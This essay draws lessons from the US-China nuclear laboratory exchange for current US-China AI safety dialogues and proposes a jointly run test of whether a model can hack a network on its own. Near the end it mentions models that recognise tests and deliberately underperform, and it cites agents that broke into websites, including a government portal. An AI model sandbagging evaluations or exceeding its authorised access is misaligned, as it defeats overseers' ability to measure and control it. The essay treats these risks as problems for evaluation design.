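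According to Hecker, the academies discussed broad questions of international security and science. Their achievements are harder to determine. Wang suggests that the dialogue may have helped persuade the Chinese government to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The order of events fits, but China signed the test ban only after finishing a last series of tests, so the needs of its weapons programme evidently had a lot to do with the timing.

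Hecker also summarizes a 2020 assessment in which Brad Roberts, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, reviewed several semi-official nuclear dialogues with China. Roberts found that the dialogues had helped each side understand the other's doctrines and terminology but had not produced lasting policy changes or reduced mistrust much.

### The laboratory exchange

Contact between the weapons laboratories began long before there was a programme for it. The main intermediary was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who first visited Los Alamos in 1978. He later arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, in a trip that Los Alamos National Laboratory dates to 1982. Yang clearly had very good connections, but his own work at the site became widely known only from an obituary in 2022.

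The Americans learned a lot from these visits. Agnew told his hosts that he was interested in geology, picked up pieces of drilled rock with their permission and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that three of them were associated with intelligence work. *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, reports that what visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. When the Chinese asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

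The formal exchange dates from July 1994, when Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to set it up. The American weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia took part, and the Americans sent no money to China. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, by Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China programmes, lists three purposes: technical help with arms control, greater trust through information about how each country ran its nuclear facilities, and lasting professional relationships.

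Both governments called the exchange unofficial but supervised it closely. Six American agencies sat on an oversight group chaired by the State Department. China's defence science commission paid for the weapons laboratory's activities and gave final approval until a reorganization in 1998. The American scientists, too, therefore came fairly close to taking part under their government's direction.

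| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
| Guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Joint demonstration near Beijing in 1998. The Chinese provided the site, the material and measuring equipment; the Americans provided sensors, an alarm computer and software |
| Export controls | Workshop in Beijing in 1997. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend |
| Atmospheric modelling for test-ban monitoring | Joint project from 1997 |
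| Seismic signals from mining | The Americans proposed an experiment in 1996; two Chinese institutes declined |
| Electronic locks against unauthorized use of a weapon | The Chinese asked Agnew for help; American officials refused |
| Warhead safety and basic physics | Hecker and his hosts wanted to include them; the State Department kept the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards |

One of the institutes that declined the seismic experiment feared that the data might reveal the yields of past Chinese tests, a reasonable worry after what the Americans had done with the rocks from Lop Nur.

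Hecker's visit to the Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang in October 1994 gives some idea of how far the Chinese scientists could be believed. They were open with him about many things, including the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. They expected their government to sign the test ban but said they needed a few more tests first, to make their weapons safer. They did not tell him that their laboratory was carrying out a test that week.

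Hecker now relies on a 2025 book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who describes the October test as a step towards more advanced warheads that could later let one missile carry several. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive, so Hecker's hosts had told him the truth about the treaty and part of the truth about the tests. He had good reason to believe their forecast about the treaty, because it came with the unwelcome news that China would continue testing. Their remark about safety deserved less weight, since they would probably have given that reason whether or not it was true.

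### The Cox Report and the evidence for it

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some information about six other American warheads. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology, and that October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In January 1999 the committee concluded, in a classified report, that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

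The *New York Times* published the story that March, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but never with espionage, and a judge kept him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge released him with an apology. Hecker, who defends the laboratory in most respects, thinks the plea understated Lee's "egregious" security violations.

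The committee was right that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the matter for the director of central intelligence, agreed. According to Hecker's summary, the panel thought the information had probably sped up Chinese weapons development, but that China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel had not yet seen any effect on China's deployed weapons. Even modest hints could still have been valuable to China, which had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States.

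The evidence that the exchange was responsible is much weaker. The informant appeared in 1995, and the laboratories held their first joint workshops in fiscal year 1996, so the secrets he revealed had almost certainly reached China before the programme's work began. The dates do not rule out leaks through the looser contacts of the 1980s. But Hecker says that nobody has proved espionage at Los Alamos in the nearly thirty years since. Scholars at Stanford University also judged some of the committee's facts wrong and a number of its conclusions "unwarranted".

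Writing from Livermore, Marco Di Capua (1999) responded to the Cox committee in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. According to the paper's abstract, the committee had suggested that scientists were meeting without controls, when elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. Di Capua had an obvious interest in defending the exchange. But Prindle had described the same kind of supervision in the spring of 1998, before the committee turned to the laboratories, so that description cannot have been invented afterwards. Neither account proves that the controls always worked. An oversight group in Washington could approve a workshop's topics but could not monitor informal conversations, such as those at dinner.

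The Clinton administration had ordered tighter security before the report, in February 1998 according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Scientist Connected to China Leaks Is Fired*. It hired counterintelligence veterans to run security at the laboratories and limited foreign visitors and staff trips abroad. These measures addressed the risk directly and would have allowed a supervised exchange to continue.

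### How the exchange ended

After the Cox Report, American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Jeremiah panel had advised weighing the benefits of such contact against the risks, but according to Hecker, Washington ignored that advice.

When relations improved in 2003, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, wrote to propose a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted a second letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could persuade his colleagues in Washington that it had been legal, but not that it had benefited the United States. The letter was never sent, and the weapons laboratories did not resume their exchange. In 2014 Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges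 Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* still described resuming the exchange as a sensitive subject.

Hu Side told Hecker why the wording mattered so much. Many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and the scientists who had built the country's weapons found that neighbours and even relatives treated them as thieves. The government held a gala and gave them medals. The story suggests that Qian was not simply being difficult, though it is not evidence that the accusation was false, since guilty scientists would have resented it too.

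Other contacts continued, including the academies' talks and meetings between Chinese weapons specialists and academics at Stanford. Chinese civilian institutes resumed work with the American laboratories, which helped secure radioactive material at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The Americans' main loss was their view of the Chinese weapons complex, which China was then rebuilding. The Chinese laboratory continued the cooperation with its Russian counterparts that it had begun in the early 1990s.

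### Cooperating when espionage is suspected

Hecker argues that the Chinese were less interested in American secrets than in how Americans ran a laboratory. He offers this as a defence of the exchange, but it is also a serious objection. Nobody classifies the habit of checking computer models against experiments, so no security officer would have stopped a visitor from learning it. Hecker believes the Chinese weapons laboratory later remade itself largely on the American model. If so, contact with the Americans may have strengthened a rival's nuclear forces without anyone breaking a rule.

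The exchange itself probably contributed little to this. Many Chinese students were going to American universities, published sources widely described the American approach to maintaining weapons without testing, and the programme dealt mostly with safeguards. The better conclusion is that organizers should choose subjects that would still be worth discussing if the other side passed on everything it heard. Protecting plutonium from thieves is a good example, because the United States gains if China copies the whole system. Warhead safety is harder, since advice on preventing an accidental explosion can reveal how a weapon works.

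An organizer also needs a record of what each side gave and received. By the time Qian asked for his letter, American officials were judging the programme's benefits in light of the Cox Report. A short annual statement, agreed by both governments during the exchange, might have spared Brooks the argument. It should include what one's own side learned, since Americans who complained about Chinese intelligence collection in the 1990s seldom mentioned American gains such as the rocks from Lop Nur.

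Before anyone closes a programme over a suspected leak, investigators should try to establish when the information left and who had access to it. In 1999 the date of the informant's visit already strongly suggested that the formal exchange was not the source. Keeping channels in separate institutions also helps. The Stanford meetings could continue partly because they did not depend on the Department of Energy, which was at the centre of the scandal.

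### How the Chinese case differs from the Soviet one

China, like the Soviet Union, chose its delegates and sent well-connected people. Zhou met President Ford in 1975 and became a vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body, while Hu Side ran the laboratory whose weapons were under discussion. These men could have passed American arguments to the leadership. But the evidence that they changed the leadership's mind is weaker than for Millionshchikov or Velikhov, and consists of little more than the two treaties Wang mentions.

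How free Chinese scientists were to depart from the official line, compared with Soviet scientists, depended on the decade. Zhou's public speeches followed policy as closely as any Soviet delegate's, and he spoke frankly only for a few minutes in a canteen. By 1994 China's weapons scientists had more freedom. Yang advised Hecker that he could deal with Hu Side directly if he came as a scientist, but must go through the defence commission if he came as an official, with "no mixing". Hu could approve foreign visits and collaborations on his own signature, which gave him far more freedom than Topchiev had.

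Differences in the sources make these comparisons less certain. Lüscher could read the Soviet directives. Barrett found Chinese foreign ministry files for the years around 1960, but his account of the 1970s relies heavily on Hodgkin's papers. The account of the laboratories comes mostly from Americans who took part. Hecker met candid colleagues in Mianyang but did not see their instructions or what they reported afterwards.

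The Chinese government also used attendance as a means of control. It ignored Pugwash for 25 years with few apparent consequences. In 1999 it cut off contact with the American laboratories but let its specialists keep meeting professors. After 2013 it severely restricted foreign travel by participants in Stanford's seminars, and the seminars took place in China from then on.

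## Judging and running United States–China meetings on AI safety

The Chinese government has stayed away from one dialogue for decades and restricted travel to another, so organizers of talks on artificial intelligence (AI) have to plan for both possibilities. Chinese participants have so far kept attending the AI talks. Chinese and American experts have discussed AI and national security since 2019, and the two governments returned to official talks in September 2026. Much of the discussion concerns AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control.

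### The unofficial dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest successor to the early Pugwash conferences. Prominent scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and then publish a joint statement. They first met near Oxford in October 2023, and by the summer of 2025 they had also met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

The best-known Western signatories are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who used to work at Google, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, who are both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Russell is the only one of the three Westerners who works in the United States, and none of them could commit an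 American AI company to anything.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the Beijing meeting in March 2024, was much closer to a government. The central government and the city of Beijing fund it, and *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes it as a quasi-government organization and a leading developer of advanced AI models. Guest, Aird and Heide wrote this guide for organizers of such meetings for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum, the organization behind the International Dialogues.

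In Beijing the participants agreed on "red lines", things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and Hinton had already warned publicly about AI and would have said much the same anywhere, so their signatures revealed little. People at state-funded Chinese institutions, however, would hardly have signed against the government's wishes, so their signatures suggest that Beijing tolerated the red lines, though not that it would impose them on Chinese companies.

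The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University run a separate dialogue on AI and national security. Two of its American participants, the former officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference. Hass helped to run Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit to the United States. Edelman had just appeared on stage with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the Tsinghua centre that organizes the Chinese side. The dialogue therefore has better connections to both governments than the scientists' meetings do, but probably less expertise in how AI systems work.

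The Brookings–Tsinghua group publishes little about its discussions, but it has produced a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese. The glossary is useful because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a delegate who agrees to discuss AI *anquan* may be thinking of accidents or of hackers. Guest and colleagues recommend glossaries and think that writing one can be a good basis for cooperation. A glossary also lets participants check the interpreter, which the Western scientists at Pugwash could seldom do when Pavlichenko was translating.

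It is hard to tell what else the group has achieved. Edelman makes the modest claim that unofficial talks can supply ideas that busy officials wouldn't have had time to develop. Hass says that sudden progress follows some meetings that seemed to go nowhere. He may be right, but on that view no number of fruitless meetings would count against the dialogue. An organizer should define failure in advance, for example as three meetings without a proposal that either government has asked to see.

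### Geneva and the return to official talks

The first official meeting on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced AI chips. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda.

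Both accounts are American, and a Chinese diplomat might reply that controls on the chips needed to build AI systems were an obvious subject for talks about AI. But Singer and Hass agree on the main problem, which was that one side sent engineers and the other sent diplomats. An organizer could have noticed this in advance by having the two sides exchange lists of delegates and their jobs a month before the meeting.

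Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to resume official talks. The talks began in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN.

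Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but they used different names for both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026".

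"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese announcement used "AI". The difference could matter because many researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An official who took the American name literally could conclude that an incident with an ordinary AI system was outside the channel's scope.

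The exchange planned for November was separate from the leaders' meeting that month. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, and AI was among the subjects. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November by Gilad Abiri, still described the round as set for that month. An announced date does not establish that the officials met, so as of December 2026 the exchange is best treated as planned but unconfirmed.

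The accounts of Shenzhen also differ. The day after the meeting, Bessent told an American broadcaster that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions AI makes and did not want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

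Bessent's account may be accurate, since Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But until the Chinese government confirms it, it is one side's summary of a private conversation. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

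Negotiating about AI alongside trade lets Bessent and He take a proposal straight to their leaders, but it also reopens the dispute that spoiled the Geneva talks. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry complained about new American rules on remote access to computing power abroad. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports the ministry's charge that the rules were meant to suppress Chinese AI. Singer thinks the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. An American delegation that takes his advice should say so before the meeting, or the Chinese may again send people to negotiate about chips.

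### Doubts about the participants, and the replies

Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American participants, even at unofficial meetings, partly because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. They thought these ties might limit what Chinese participants could say and affect how others should interpret it. They did not want to exclude anyone for having such ties, and cited the Soviet scientists at Pugwash as a precedent. The Pugwash record supports including such participants, since Topchiev and Velikhov were useful largely because of their official ties.

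A second doubt is about motives, since after Geneva an American could reasonably suspect that the Chinese talked about safety mainly to get chips. Singer replies that China has since begun to invest more in safety. His best example is the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

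Clark's remark is better evidence than a Chinese speech would be, because he works for a competitor and could compare the results with his company's. It isn't conclusive, since Anthropic has long argued that such risks are real and benefits when others agree. We also can't tell from good research at one laboratory why the Chinese government sends delegates to a meeting. But the suspicion that the Chinese have nothing to contribute on safety is harder to defend now than it was in 2024.

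The Treasury Department has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says the charge has no factual basis, but it would have said so whether or not the charge was true. An organizer does not have to settle the question, but does need to check whether a guest works for a company under sanctions, because paying for that guest's flight could break American law.

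The Americans invite suspicion too, because Hass and Edelman used to work in government and a Chinese participant may well assume that they still report to it. Edelman insists that "we are not the government", but he also praises unofficial talks for giving governments "total deniability", which is what a government would want if it were using the participants to send a message. If officials brief American participants before an AI dialogue, as the State Department did before Pugwash meetings, the participants should tell their Chinese colleagues.

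Singer wants the American government to work closely with the leading AI developers, because they know their own products best and can warn officials before anyone reveals sensitive information in a discussion. But he also warns that these companies have interests of their own. A company engineer may sincerely favour a safety test that his employer would pass and its competitors would fail. Outsiders would struggle to detect this bias, especially when the only other experts work for the competitors.

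Participants can also face consequences at home. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may regard a meeting between Americans and Chinese as improper contact with an adversary, which could damage careers. They suggest pointing to past cooperation between rivals and inviting people from other countries. Dodd attacked Pugwash even though it had participants from many countries and a good deal of cooperation to point to. Feld's method of going through the list of names and conceding whatever was true would probably serve an AI dialogue better.

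Official contact has survived at least one scandal. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned over his involvement with an alleged Chinese spy. Presidents Trump and Xi still met, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes their meeting as warm. In 1999, by contrast, the Cox Report helped to end the exchange between nuclear laboratories. The Shenzhen summit may be a poor guide to whether scientific meetings would survive a scandal, because governments can stop scientists from travelling much more easily than they can stop presidents.

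### Choosing people and money

Guest and colleagues advise organizers to invite people who will engage constructively, most of them with a technical background. Pugwash did something similar when it sought Americans who favoured its ideas, and it ended up with too few sceptics. Organizers of an AI dialogue face the same temptation, since the scientists most willing to attend a meeting on extreme risks are usually those who already worry about them. A sceptic who follows the rules of discussion can be constructive too, and if he changes his mind, people at home who share his doubts will take more notice of him than of someone who was already worried.

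Guest and colleagues advise inviting people from third countries so that participants focus less on competition between the United States and China. The Pugwash record offers little support for this. European members made Pugwash's public statements more critical of American policy, which reduced its support in Washington. The best evidence of persuasion on missile defence comes from the smaller Soviet-American study group, and Zhou Peiyuan recommended meetings of only two countries when he spoke freely at CERN. Third countries can still be useful as hosts. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland, which get on fairly well with both governments, much as Austria did with both sides in the Cold War.

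They are undecided about how many participants should return each time. Bringing in new people creates new contacts, but participants who already know each other are more likely to be frank. The study group's experience is a good reason to keep a stable core, because Millionshchikov seems to have changed his mind over several meetings with the same Americans. A stable core also makes it easier to notice when a delegate's arguments change with his government's.

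Their most useful advice on people may be that participants should understand the limits of each other's influence. Wiesner honestly described how many missiles he thought the United States needed, and Kennedy approved many more. An AI researcher can honestly tell Chinese colleagues that his company will not release a model before it passes certain tests, then learn a month later that its executives have changed the schedule. Each participant should say at the start what he can decide, whom he can advise and what he only hopes for.

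Guest and colleagues recommend funding from non-partisan sources. Pugwash's experience suggests that this is necessary but not enough. The Ford Foundation was as respectable a donor as the Americans could have found, yet according to Rabinowitch it tried to replace him. Several modest donors are safer than one large one, provided that the dialogue can survive losing any one of them.

If an AI company pays for a dialogue, the participants are discussing rules for their own sponsor, a conflict of interest that Pugwash never had. Money from the company's founders or large investors is only slightly better. Chinese funding can raise similar problems. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both builds models and receives public money, so it had two reasons to care about the outcome of any dialogue whose costs it covered as host.

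Organizers should at least publish who paid and how much. Brookings describes its supporters as "a diverse array of funders", but a suspicious senator could not learn from this who pays for the dialogue with Tsinghua. Published financial accounts would have spared Feld much of his search for CIA money in 1967.

### Confidentiality, statements and reports

Guest and colleagues recommend something like the Chatham House Rule, which is close to Pugwash's rule against attributing remarks. Pugwash's rule helped, but it did not stop the Soviet delegation from complaining to Moscow about Doty. The organizer of an AI dialogue should assume that Chinese participants will have to report to someone, that some Americans will choose to, and that company employees may have to tell their legal departments. Saying this at the first session is more honest than promising secrecy that nobody can enforce.

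They also suggest that organizers consider keeping the participant list confidential or publishing only some names. This might persuade a nervous engineer to come, but it would have made Pugwash much harder to defend, because Feld could answer the story about the Italian poster only by discussing the people on it. A partial list may be the worst choice, since readers will wonder about the missing names. An organizer should publish the names unless someone faces real danger at home, and even then should publish the number of people omitted and the kind of work they do.

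Their case for publishing a summary after the meeting is stronger. An American developer might skip a burdensome precaution because it expects Chinese developers to skip it too, and they might reason the same way. If experts from both countries say publicly that they are worried, each side has less reason to assume that the other will not act. The argument works best when readers have reason to believe the signatories, so the organizer should choose commitments that people inside the companies or governments can confirm.

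A text on principles is safer, as it was in Vienna in 1958. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 could agree on red lines because the red lines named no country or company. A statement that judged current policies would probably be as lopsided as the one from Karlovy Vary. The participants should also approve the English and Chinese texts together and keep a list of the terms they could not agree on, which would have helped the presidents' staffs in September.

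Even a carefully worded text will not control how state media use the meeting. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the Chinese state broadcaster. The post's writer talked to a former OpenAI engineer, to a core participant in the unofficial dialogues, and to California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could move ahead of Washington. The writer reported that the prospects for cooperation had improved and listed three aims for the November talks, including a greater say for other countries.

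This is far milder than *Pravda*'s campaign of 1957, and McNerney may have been happy with it. But a reader could get the impression that well-informed Americans shared the Chinese aims. Trump did not share all of them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that he used the Shenzhen summit to reject any form of "globalist" AI regulation. Americans who talk to Chinese media after a dialogue should keep their own record of what they said.

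The participants can be more specific in a report to the governments. Edelman, who has received such reports, says that officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. A short report that answers a question officials already face has the best chance of being read. The participants should openly send the same report to both governments. They should also tell officials about the meeting beforehand, because Guest and colleagues warn that governments may otherwise see it as an unauthorized attempt to conduct foreign policy.

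The incident channel is a good subject for such a report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the governments have defined an incident and who would answer at each end. A writer for Yuyuan Tantian asks which events the governments must report, how quickly and with what information. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises the hardest case, in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, get into sensitive American or Chinese systems. Neither government would have an obvious way to prove that it had not ordered the attack. The worry is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

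An unofficial group could write down ten such cases and ask former officials from both countries what they would want to know in the first hour and by the next day. The answers would not bind anyone, but they would show where the two sides mean different things by "incident", which is much better to learn before an attack than during one.

### What technical material to share

Guest and colleagues worry that safety dialogues could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI. Companies might then keep their staff away, faster progress might leave less time for safety work, and more people would be able to build a dangerous system. Guest and colleagues recommend setting rules against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants who can be relied on to follow those rules, and focusing on conceptual questions.

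Limiting meetings to conceptual discussion would prevent most leaks, but it would also remove much of their value. A participant acting on state instructions can easily agree that powerful AI must remain under human control without revealing anything or doing anything about it. American instruments in Kazakhstan produced better evidence than years of speeches because that evidence was specific. AI meetings would do better to follow the example of the laboratory exchange and use material that would still be worth sharing if the other side passed all of it on.

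Singer wants the two countries to discuss how to organize red teams, groups that try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. But he thinks neither side should explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that it has fed into models. The table applies these rough limits and the lesson of the laboratories to some likely requests.

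| Material | Suggested treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to organize a red team | Share | Both countries gain if the other finds its weaknesses earlier |
| Definitions of an incident and deadlines for reporting one | Share | The channel cannot work without them |
| Scoring rules and harmless practice tasks | Share | Each side needs them to repeat a test |
| An unrepaired weakness in a particular model | Tell only its developer | Others could exploit it |
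| Prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data | Withhold | They work just as well for an attacker |
| Specialist biological data used in testing | Withhold | The data could help someone make a weapon |
| Training methods that make models follow instructions more reliably | Decide case by case | A more obedient model is safer in some ways and more useful for any purpose |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more attractive to customers. A participant who described an improved version of the method to a Chinese colleague would be discussing safety while also giving away part of his employer's product. Companies should therefore decide before the meeting whether such material can be shared, because an engineer would have trouble judging over dinner what a method is worth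 to a competitor.

Guest and colleagues also suggest avoiding military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages people to think about winning. This is sensible advice for scientists whose main expertise is in accidents and testing, since they would have little to add on weapons and their governments would be more nervous about letting them attend. But it needn't apply to every dialogue. Pugwash discussed little except weapons, and Brookings and Tsinghua have managed to talk about AI and national security for seven years.

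### A joint statement and a repeatable test

In his November speech, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Guest and colleagues had suggested such tests as a subject for dialogues three years earlier, as had many other researchers, so the speech is no evidence that the dialogues influenced him. But an unofficial group working on tests would be doing something that at least one government says it wants.

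Suppose an American organizer wants to know whether a new Chinese model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it cannot. (The numbers in this example are invented.) At a dialogue, scientists from both countries, including one from the model's developer, sign a statement that no AI system should carry out such attacks on its own. The developer would probably let its scientist sign whether or not the model had this ability, so the signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the organizer's estimate.

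Suppose the two sides also agree on a test. They build a practice network with no connection to the outside world and write down which version of the model they will use, what tools it gets, how long it may try and what counts as a break-in. Each team runs the model 200 times on its own computers. The model passes if it breaks in fewer than 20 times. The teams exchange their full results at the same moment, before discussing them, so that neither can adjust its figures to match the other's.

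AI systems do not behave identically every time, so the results won't match exactly. If the Chinese team counts 12 break-ins and the American team 15, chance easily explains the difference. If the Chinese count 12 and the Americans 40, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. The teams should then look for a difference in the model or its tools and consider whether someone misreported the results, a kind of check that two signatures on a statement don't allow.

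| What the organizer learns | Probability if the model cannot attack unaided | Probability if it can | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it cannot (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's scientist signs the statement | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 53% |
| The model passes a sound test | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 79% |
| The model passes a test that someone can cheat | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 58% |
| The model fails a sound test | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 6% |
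| The model fails a test that someone can cheat | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 14% |

A pass on the sound test is worth far more than the signature, but most of that advantage disappears if cheating is possible. The developer might supply a version trained to do badly at hacking, or the model might recognize the test and hold back, as some models have done in experiments. Even then, a failure is informative, because hardly anyone cheats to look dangerous. The two sides should therefore promise in advance to exchange every result. Otherwise, a developer could keep failures to itself and repeat the test until the model passes.

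The second team's result mainly protects against false reporting. It does little to protect against a badly designed test, because both teams would make the same mistake. If the practice network is unrealistically hard to attack, the Americans and the Chinese will get the same falsely reassuring result.

### Where the comparison with seismology fails

Joint testing of AI models would be harder to arrange than the seismic project of 1986. Velikhov could take Cochran's proposal to Gorbachev, and the Soviet government controlled the land around the test site. An American scientist who wants to test his country's most advanced model needs a private company's permission. Edelman points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is largely a private invention, and that no state has a monopoly on it. He adds that companies usually get no seat at intergovernmental meetings, so even the official talks may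 exclude the people who could grant that permission.

The Americans may have more trouble than the Chinese in getting a company to accept a test. The Chinese government could probably press a Chinese company to accept one. The American government has less control over its companies, and its president dislikes regulating them. Evangelista's "paradox of state strength" may therefore extend to access to AI models. The American organizer should get a company's written consent before proposing a test to the Chinese, or he may have to withdraw his half of the bargain.

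The test can also teach people how to build the kind of system it is meant to detect. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to give it good tools and clever instructions so that it performs as well as it can. A team that becomes skilled at this has learned to build a better hacking system. To avoid passing on that skill, each side could keep its methods secret and share only the practice network and the results. But a low score might then mean only that its testers had not tried hard enough, so the two sides' results would be harder to compare.

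Even if the United States and China fully shared their testing methods, AI tests would be less reliable than the seismometers used to detect nuclear explosions. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground hole, as the Americans argued in the 1950s, but physicists could calculate how large the hole had to be. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, and nobody can yet calculate how far below. Singer describes tests for AI as nascent and largely unstandardized, and he notes that models change after release, when developers update them and users discover new abilities. Test results may therefore be out of date within a few months.

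The other major difference is that instruments abroad could detect many Soviet nuclear tests, but no instrument abroad can detect a model that a Chinese or American laboratory has trained but not released. A joint test covers only the models that participants agree to hand over.

The easiest model to start with is one that anyone can download. The teams would need no company's permission to test it, and with identical copies they could not disagree about which version they had tested. They would still have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities and whether their practice network resembled a real one. They would learn how closely their measurements agree when neither side has anything to hide, though the results could not reassure either government about the other's secret systems.
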